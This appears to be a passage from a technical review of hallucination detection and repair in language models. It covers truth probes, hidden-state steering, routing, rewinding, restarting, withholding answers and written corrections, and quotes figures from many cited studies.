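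In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) ran a similar test on models from four families. When asked to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, the models accepted 41% to 89% of the falsehoods believed at that time, compared with 3% to 6% normally. A truth probe's readings shifted the same way, and at the answer position their correlation with the model's answers was 0.82 to 0.94.

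But that reading accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect on the answers, and removing the truth directions reduced the effect by 0% to 13%. If the persona raised acceptance from 5% to 65%, for example, removing the directions would lower acceptance by at most 8 points. The persona changes both the reading and the answer, so the two can correlate closely even if the model doesn't use the reading to produce the answer.

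Ghosh tested only linear probes, which might miss information about truth that the model uses. The model might also hold several copies of the same information, in which case removing one would have little effect. And a model playing a part doesn't necessarily lack the correct information. The study is better evidence about what a high correlation can prove than about ordinary hallucination.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found the same gap in Pythia, the family that supplied four of the seven models in the TriviaQA study. Xun tested six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in their training. By step 1,000 of 143,000, probes could read the target variable in four artificial tasks with an AUROC of at least 0.99. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, adding the probe's direction changed the model's preference for the right token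 no more than random directions of the same length did. In four early cases it weakened that preference, and in one it strengthened it. About two of the 48 results would fall outside the normal range by chance.

At step 1,000, the 12-billion-parameter model's own output had an AUROC of 0.524, barely better than guessing. The probe was probably detecting something in the prompt that the model hadn't yet learned to use. By the end of training, the output's AUROC had reached 0.909, but steering along the probe's direction still had no clear effect, so the model had apparently learned to answer without relying on that direction.

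A probe can also predict the wrong thing. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that a probe placed just before a model first mentions a candidate answer may be detecting the coming mention, which needn't be the final answer. The paper also warns that a probe's failure to learn doesn't prove that the information is absent. That warning applies to the claim by Roy and colleagues that their small models contain no hallucination signal. Their best probe for GPT-2 Small scored 0.677, slightly higher than the 0.671 for Qwen2.5-7B.

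### Late in the layers and late in the text

An edit at position 0 can still be late in the network's sequence of layers, because an edit in a top layer leaves few layers to process it. The best position-0 probe was 85% of the way up the network in Qwen2.5-7B, but only 25% in Pythia-6.9B and 9% in GPT-2 Small, so a late layer can't be the general reason steering failed in those models.

A system can act on a warning from a later layer than the one it needs to edit without losing any text. If a probe in layer 20 gives a warning at position 0, the system can discard that computation and run the same token again with an edit in layer 5. If the warning comes at position 3, the model has already written three tokens, which the system has to delete or work around.

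In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) describe a signal that appears late in the layers but still affects the answer. They gave Qwen3.5-0.8B a question with two contradictory documents, one saying, for example, that Ireland became independent in 1922 and the other in 1985. A direction in layer 13 of 24 showed which document the model was following, with an AUROC of 0.994.

The logit lens can estimate when a preference first appears by applying the output formula to a hidden state from a middle layer as if it were the final one. Across 30 questions, a preference between the first tokens of the two answers appeared at a median of layer 4.5. The more readable signal, from a small group of neurons that feed the layer-13 direction, appeared several layers later, at layer 11. The exact distance is uncertain because the two onsets were measured in different ways and the logit lens can be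 unreliable below the top layers.

Steering along the layer-13 direction nevertheless changed the answers. Without steering, the model followed the second document 51.5% of the time. Steering one way raised this to 74.7%, and steering the other way lowered it to 32.2%, while random directions had almost no effect. The steering covered the last 32 tokens of the prompt and a few tokens around the start of the answer. In Gemma 3 1B, much weaker steering changed the chosen document in only 28 of 960 trials, compared with 2 for a random direction.

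However, the AUROC of 0.994 uses an average over the tokens of the answer, and probes at the end of the prompt were much weaker. A system that waited for the clearest signal would already have written the answer, although it could apply the direction found this way earlier on other questions. The task is also easier to steer than factual recall, because both answers are in the prompt and the edit only has to favour one document over the other.

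The order can also be reversed, so that a signal is readable before it can influence the output. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) studied how Llama 3.3 70B represents its user's expertise. A probe distinguished four levels of expertise best at layer 8 of 80, with 79% accuracy, and was close to chance by layer 40. They then took the difference between the hidden states for two levels and added it at various layers. Adding it at layer 8 produced 1% of the full effect on a reading in the last layer, while adding it at layer 36 produced 86%.

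Some of that rise is expected, because a change made near the last layer has fewer layers to fade in before it is measured. But a check without a probe gave a similar result. Edits in late layers changed about a third of the five most likely next tokens, while edits at layer 8 changed hardly any. The experiment covered one model and 28 artificial conversations. If the pattern also holds for truth, choosing a steering layer by probe accuracy, as Roy and colleagues did, could put the edit where it has the least effect. They also tried the last layer, but the layer that works might lie between that one and the one they chose by probe accuracy.

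### First-step edits that recover the answer

The best evidence that position 0 isn't too late comes from edits that supply the correct answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested eight Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model received 500 short factual questions, preceded by three worked examples that led it to begin its answer immediately. They counted a question as a failure if the model gave another token a higher score than the first token of the correct answer.

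For each failure, they edited the final hidden state h at position 0. Let u be a vector of length 1 that points along the correct token's row of the output matrix, and let π = h · u be the token's current support. The edit replaces h with

h + (T − π)u

where T is the median support among answers that the model gets right by itself. Suppose the correct token has a score of 12, the leading wrong token has 14, and support of T would give the correct token 17. The edit may also raise the wrong token a little, say to 15, because the two tokens' vectors overlap. The correct token now wins. If the wrong token had started at 18, it would have risen to 19 and stayed ahead.

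This edit made the correct first token win in 83.0% to 92.2% of failures, depending on the model. Random edits of the same size succeeded in at most 0.6%. Reducing the wrong token's support to a level typical of successful answers made the correct token win in only 2.6% to 7.6%. In five Qwen3 models, raising the correct token's support worked less well, succeeding in 47.0% to 85.4%.

The edit requires knowing the correct token in advance, so it is close to writing the token by hand, and a high success rate is unsurprising. A probe can't provide such an edit because it indicates only that an answer is likely to be wrong. But the result does separate the effect of the edit's timing from the effect of its direction. This experiment and the seven-model study both made a single edit at position 0, but only this experiment, which used a different vector for each answer, recovered answers. The seven-model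 study used the same vector throughout.

An earlier version of the same paper also shows how a software error can produce a negative result. Ruscio and Thompson had concluded that the edit almost never worked in Qwen2.5-3B, but their code had normalised the final hidden state twice. After they corrected the error and revised the prompts and the selection of questions, the edit worked in 90.7% of that model's failures.

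A second experiment used questions that a model answered correctly with one prompt format and wrongly with another. Instead of inserting the answer's own vector, the researchers copied the hidden state at the end of the successful prompt into the failing one, about three quarters of the way up the layers. This recovered the correct first token in 55.6% to 88.9% of cases, compared with at most 12.0% when the copied state came from a different question. There were only 18 to 45 prompt pairs per model, but the comparison shows, as Akarlar's patches did not, that the state just before the answer contains information about the particular fact and that this information affects which token the model writes.

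The correct token was sometimes readable inside the model even when the model failed to write it. Using the logit lens on the middle layers, Ruscio and Thompson found that the correct token outscored up to eight answers of the same kind, such as other cities, in 23% to 42% of failures. These failures were no easier to correct. When the researchers compared them with unreadable failures in which the correct token trailed by a similar amount, the edit succeeded less often on the readable ones in all eight models, although the difference could be due to chance in three of them.

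Recovering the first token often didn't recover the full answer. When the models continued generating after the edit, they answered correctly in 30.5% to 38.0% of the original failures. In Llama 3.1 8B, the edit recovered the first token in 84.6% of failures but the full answer in 38.0%. As in the "Adam Levine" example, the model can start with a correct token and go wrong at the next one, when the edit is no longer active.

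## Withholding, restarting and repairing an answer after a warning

Besides steering, a system can respond to a warning by sending the question elsewhere, deleting some or all of the text, or keeping the text and adding a correction. How late a warning can come and still be useful depends on which of these the system does.

| Response | Latest useful warning | What happens to the text so far |
|---|---|---|
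| Route the question to another system | before the first token | there is none yet |
| Steer the rest of the answer | while the answer is still open | it stays |
| Rewind to the disputed token | before the reader sees that token | everything from that token on goes |
| Restart from the prompt | before the reader sees the answer | all of it goes |
| Withhold the answer | before the reader sees the answer | all of it goes |
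| Write a correction | any time | it stays, followed by the correction |

A system that rewinds, restarts or withholds answers can give its detector more time by holding text in a buffer before showing it to the reader. If the system shows each token only after the model has written the next 30, a warning that comes less than 30 tokens late is still in time. At 50 tokens a second, the reader waits 0.6 seconds longer. The buffer doesn't help with hallucinations that the detector misses, and the streaming detectors tested on RAGTruth missed most hallucinations.

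### Routing before the first token

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that needs only the question. Its detector, a small neural network, reads the hidden states of the question's tokens in one middle layer of the model and estimates how likely the model is to answer correctly. If the estimate is low, the system passes the question to a stronger model or to one that can look up evidence. The first model starts answering while the detector runs, so there is no delay if the question stays with that model, and routing it adds less than the time needed to write one token.

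Across three models and four question-answering datasets, detection from the question alone gave AUROCs of 0.712 to 0.873. Reading the answer as well added 0.012 to 0.069. These figures use the best layer for each combination of model and dataset, which raises both sets of scores. Acting early therefore makes detection only slightly less accurate.

It is less clear whether routing improves the final answers. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the paper reports 85.7% accuracy over all questions and 91.6% when the system sets aside the fifth with the lowest confidence. These figures imply that the model would have answered 62% of the rejected questions correctly. Routing them helps only if the other system gets more than 62% of them right, and refusing to answer them would withhold more correct answers than wrong ones.

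The figures are doubtful. Elsewhere the paper gives the same model's accuracy on TriviaQA as 56.7%. It also reports an area of 0.875 under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions kept, but the points it quotes from that curve imply an area of at least 0.93. The paper does not report the accuracy of the router and the stronger model together.

Hallucinations can also be predicted before the answer begins in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *HALP* (Kogilathota, G and colleagues, 2026) probed eight of these models before generation and reached AUROCs of up to 0.93. In most models, the probes worked best on the question's tokens, where the model had already combined text and image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image features alone gave an AUROC of about 0.79. The researchers propose using such probes to decline or reroute risky questions.

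When a model samples its answers, a probe applied at the end of the prompt can't predict which runs will fail. This limits routing less than other responses to a warning, because routing only requires identifying questions the model often gets wrong.

### Steering the words still to come

*FACTCHECKMATE* (Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to predict and prevent hallucinations from hidden states. Its classifier averaged the hidden states over the question and predicted whether the answer would be wrong. It was right 66% to 77% of the time, on test sets where guessing would give 50%. When it predicted an error, a second network computed an edit from the last hidden state of the prompt and applied it before the first token was generated. Each question therefore got its own edit, whereas the seven-model study used one vector for every question. GPT-4o, acting as judge,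 preferred the edited answers at least 60% of the time, but this doesn't show how many false answers became true.

The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a system that waits for signs of trouble during the answer. It monitors AntAngelMed, a medical model with 100 billion parameters, using probes for four things:

- whether the text is making a claim with clinical consequences
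- whether the response as a whole is heading towards a harmful conclusion
- whether an error is likely within the next 32 tokens
- whether an error has just become identifiable

Steering starts when the first signal is high and the second is either very high, or moderately high and supported by one of the other two signals.

The steering itself uses a second version of the model, which the researchers trained to make medical errors such as wrong doses. At each step, the system computes

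new score = (1 + α) × original score − α × error-prone score

for the 50 tokens that the original model ranks highest, with α = 2. Suppose the original model gives the right dose a score of 10 and a wrong dose 11, and the error-prone version gives them 8 and 12. The original model would write the wrong dose. The new scores are 30 − 16 = 14 for the right dose and 33 − 24 = 9 for the wrong one, so the right dose wins.

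After steering, graders no longer rated 25.03% of the erroneous responses as errors. About half of these (12.58% of the errors) became safe, and the rest became uncertain. Steering also made 1.84% of the safe responses worse. The report gives higher rates for the responses in which steering started, where 15.22% of the erroneous ones became safe and 6.78% of the safe ones got worse. Dividing the overall rates by these higher rates shows that steering started in about 83% of the erroneous responses and 27% of the safe ones.

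Leaving aside uncertain responses, that trade increases the number of safe answers only if more than about 13% of the model's original responses are wrong. Below that rate, it introduces more failures than it repairs.

In 55% of the harmful responses where steering started, it started no later than the point at which the error became identifiable, and in the rest it started later. The report doesn't give separate repair rates for these two groups, so it doesn't directly test whether late steering works less well. A version that steered for at most 64 tokens repaired 11.72% of errors, nearly as many as steering without that limit, but it also used a larger α, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of duration.

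Steering only on demand should also be faster. Running both versions of the model throughout raised the average response time from 37 to 61 seconds, whereas the 64-token version would take an estimated 39 seconds. Constant steering also lowered the model's average score on AIME competition problems from 66.7% to 60.0%. The on-demand system never activated on those problems, so its score stayed the same.

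### Going back to the disputed token

Rewinding deletes the text from the first false token onwards and lets the model write again from there. In the 600-token derivation with a wrong name starting at token 108, rewinding after an alarm ten tokens late would discard 11 tokens, whereas restarting would discard 118. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, points out that once a model has named the wrong person, steering the later words may produce only a fluent sentence about that person, whereas deleting the name allows a different one.

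To repair an answer, the system has to locate where the error began, which is harder than detecting that the answer is wrong, and then avoid repeating it. Greedy decoding from the same point would produce the same wrong token again, so the system must forbid that token, use sampling, or steer the second attempt.

*SingProbe* tested a related use of probes, for safety rather than truth. The researchers took 16 openings that could lead to safe or unsafe responses, sampled 24 continuations of 64 tokens for each, and scored every continuation before the model went further. Discarding the half with the highest scores lowered the share of unsafe responses from about 76% to 53%. The probe could evidently be used to choose between drafts before the unsafe part was complete.

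The shortest possible rewind is one token. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3-1.7B process each plausible next token. They then score each resulting hidden state with a linear probe and keep the token with the best score. The probe uses a state that exists only after the model has processed the token, but the system can still reject that token.

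To train the probe, the researchers stopped the model at an uncertain point in each of 500 mathematics problems. They appended each candidate token with a probability of at least 1% and sampled 128 continuations from each to see how often it led to the right answer. The success rates of the best and worst candidates at a given point differed by an average of 7.3 percentage points. The signal was weak when two candidates differed by at least 8 points. The best probe distinguished the better candidate from the worse with an AUROC of 0.587, compared with 0.509 for the token's own probability.

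They then fitted the probe on 400 of the problems and used it to choose up to 64 tokens per response on the other 100. Accuracy rose from 50.21% to 54.51%, a gain of 4.30 points (95% interval, 0.60 to 8.28). Picking among the same candidates at random gained 1.63 points, with an interval that includes zero. The probe therefore beat random choice by 2.67 points, but the paper gives no interval for that difference. So the experiment is stronger evidence for changing tokens at uncertain points than for using the probe to choose the replacements.

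Much larger gains are possible when a stronger model supplies the tokens. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, let the small Qwen3-0.6B base model solve mathematics problems while Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, computed its own prediction at every step. Where the two disagreed sharply, Qwen3-8B wrote one token and then handed control back. Disagreement was measured by the cross-entropy

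s = −Σ P(v) ln R(v)

where P is the small model's distribution, R is the stronger model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is high when the small model favours tokens that the stronger one considers unlikely.

Across 400 problems, this corrected 152 wrong answers and made only three right ones wrong. Average accuracy rose from 13.0% to 29.1% with about 4% of tokens replaced, and to 52.4% with about 13% replaced, compared with 78.1% for Qwen3-8B alone.

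In the control experiments, replacing the first quarter of the tokens gave 25.7%, no better than replacing a random quarter (26.4%), and both did worse than replacing the right 4%. Sharp disagreements tended to come early, but which tokens were replaced mattered more than how early they came.

This method uses no probe, and it runs the stronger model at every step, so it saves no computation over using that model throughout. Shen and colleagues present it as a diagnostic tool. The small model is also unusually easy to help because it has not been trained to follow instructions. In one example, it repeats its solution endlessly until a replaced token makes it stop and check.

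### Restarting from the prompt

Restarting discards the whole answer and samples a new one from the prompt. If the model is right with probability p in each run, and the system catches every false answer, the chance of getting the first right answer on attempt k is

(1 − p)^(k − 1) × p

and the average number of attempts is 1/p. The Myanmar prompt produced 3 correct answers in 20, so p is 0.15 and the system needs 6.7 attempts on average. The chance of success is 56% within five attempts and 96% within 20. Since 20 runs give only a rough estimate, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 5% to 36%, which would mean an average of 3 to 19 attempts.

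Seven attempts at a short answer take little compute. Resampling also compares well with editing hidden states. On the eight prompts that Akarlar patched, fresh samples were correct 10.4% of the time. If the prompts had similar rates, four samples would include a correct answer in about 36% of cases, compared with 33.3% for the four-position patch.

For the Edict of Valstrom prompt, however, the model invented details in 19 of 20 runs, so a correct answer would take about 20 attempts. The model never correctly answered nine of the 22 prompts about invented subjects. Restarting is pointless for the Valstrom prompt because a system can immediately give the correct response, which is that no such edict is known. A prompt-end probe could help a system choose between restarting and saying that the subject is unknown, since it can estimate how often the model fails on a prompt.

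### What the detector's mistakes cost

No real detector catches every false answer. Let m be the chance that it misses a false answer and f the chance that it flags a correct one. The chance that the system accepts an attempt is then

s = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)m

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that the average number of attempts in any such loop is 1/s. The share of accepted answers that are correct is p(1 − f)/s. The last row of the table uses the error rates of the probe with LoRA adapters for entities in long answers.

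| Detector | Myanmar: attempts | Myanmar: final answer correct | Valstrom: attempts | Valstrom: final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 6.7 | 100% | 20 | 100% |
| Misses 5%, flags 10% of correct answers | 5.6 | 76% | 10.8 | 49% |
| Misses 28%, flags 10% of correct answers | 2.7 | 36% | 3.2 | 14% |

With the last detector, the loop ends sooner, but mostly because it accepts a false answer. The problem is worst on hard questions, where false answers far outnumber correct ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same result for a checker that never rejects a correct answer. If the model is right 9 times in 10, only about 3% of the answers accepted with the last detector are wrong.

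These formulas assume that the detector's errors are independent from one attempt to the next. In practice, it may give "Yangon" a similar score each time. If it fails to flag that wrong answer once, it will probably fail again, so the system will probably accept the first "Yangon" the model generates. If it always flags "Naypyidaw", the system never accepts the right answer. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), Stroebl and colleagues showed in 2024 that wrong programs that pass their tests limit what resampling can achieve in coding, and that the best number of attempts is often small.

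A more cautious policy replaces each flagged answer with a single new attempt. This can also break a correct answer. If a share P of the flagged answers are wrong, and the retry repairs wrong answers at rate R and breaks correct ones at rate B, the average gain per flag is

P × R − (1 − P) × B

When the retry is a fresh sample from the same prompt, R equals p and B equals 1 − p, so the expression reduces to P − (1 − p). Retrying therefore helps only if flagged answers are wrong more often than fresh ones.

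Restarting helps only if the flagged answers are wrong more often than their replacements. A probe applied at the end of the prompt can't meet this condition. It gives every answer sampled from that prompt the same score, so the answers it flags are wrong exactly as often as their replacements. A reading taken later is more useful for restarting because it can depend on which answer the model wrote.

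*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how little replacing flagged answers can improve accuracy. Its detectors flagged 540 of 1,319 answers from a model that was right 27.82% of the time, and replacing all 540 gained eight correct answers. Using further evidence to choose between the old and new answers gained 15, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.091). Perfectly precise flags would have gained 58, and doubling the rate at which retries repaired wrong answers would have gained about as many, so the model's ability to find the right answer limited the gain as much as detection did.

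### Withholding the answer

Withholding an answer works however late the warning comes, as long as the reader hasn't seen the answer, but the system also withholds some correct answers. Huang's review separates three quantities: coverage (the share of questions answered), the error rate among those answers, and the product of the two, which is the share of all questions that get a wrong answer.

In the experiment that stopped Llama 3.3 70B at the first alarm, stopping removed most of the wrong answers, but about half of the remaining answers were still wrong. The share of wrong answers removed and the error rate among the remaining answers therefore need separate reporting.

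Whether the alarm is worth using depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer counts as 1, a refusal as 0 and a wrong answer as −c, the model in that experiment scores 212 − 549c per 1,000 questions without the alarm and 96 − 95c with it. The alarm improves the score if c is above about 0.26, meaning a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good.

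A system can also withhold part of an answer. If a source gives the place of an event but not its date, the system can drop the date and keep the place. Huang describes a method called conformal factuality that splits a draft into separate claims and removes the least reliable ones. It uses labelled examples to set the threshold for removing claims, so that errors stay below a chosen rate. This guarantee holds on average over similar questions, not for each answer.

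### Writing a correction

Once the reader has seen a false statement, the only way to correct it is to add more text. A written correction can also help the model, even if the false statement stays in its context.

Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, tested this on symbolic mathematics. Software extracts each equation as the model completes it, and a computer algebra system evaluates both sides, substituting sample values for any variables. If the two sides differ, the software keeps the false step, deletes everything the model wrote after it, and appends a message worded as the model's own second thought. The message includes a statement that the line above is wrong, the two conflicting values, and an announcement of another try, but not the right answer.

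| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Answers that received a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 22% |

Each model answered 2,700 problems five times under each condition. The checks made the answers 6% to 7% longer. Among answers with a detectable error, accuracy was 6 to 10 points higher than for comparable answers without corrections. Accuracy hardly changed for other answers. In Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the gain came from problems that the model otherwise solved only some of the time, which is also the kind of problem where restarting works.

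These results count against the idea that a false step in the text determines the answer. Even with the step still there, a sentence contradicting it was sometimes enough to change the answer. But the warning came from an outside checker that uses no hidden states, and it came quickly, leaving an average of only 1.4 to 15.6 tokens to delete. It also identified the error. A probe could trigger a similar message but couldn't supply the two values, and the comparison with uninterrupted generation doesn't show how much those values contributed. Huang notes that on reasoning tasks, asking a model to reconsider without outside evidence can leave errors in place or add new ones. The checker also can't detect a misread question or a valid calculation from a false premise.

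### Models that change course by themselves

Models occasionally abandon a wrong answer and restart without any outside warning. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering every token towards an unrelated subject. Llama 3.3 70B, steered towards body positions, began to write about standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to probability. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 responses, although the steering continued. The four smaller models did so in less than 1% of responses.

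Without steering, the model never restarted in 7,892 trials, presumably because it had stayed on the subject. When the unsteered model was given an answer that had already gone off topic, it restarted only 7% to 13.5% of the time, but about 95% of those restarts succeeded. The off-topic text alone was therefore enough to prompt some corrections.

Simply telling a model to stop and get back on track if it noticed a digression raised the rate of successful restarts under steering from 3.8% to 14.8%. But a digression is much easier to notice than a false fact. Text about body positions is plainly out of place in an answer about probability, while "Yangon" looks like a good answer to a question about a capital.
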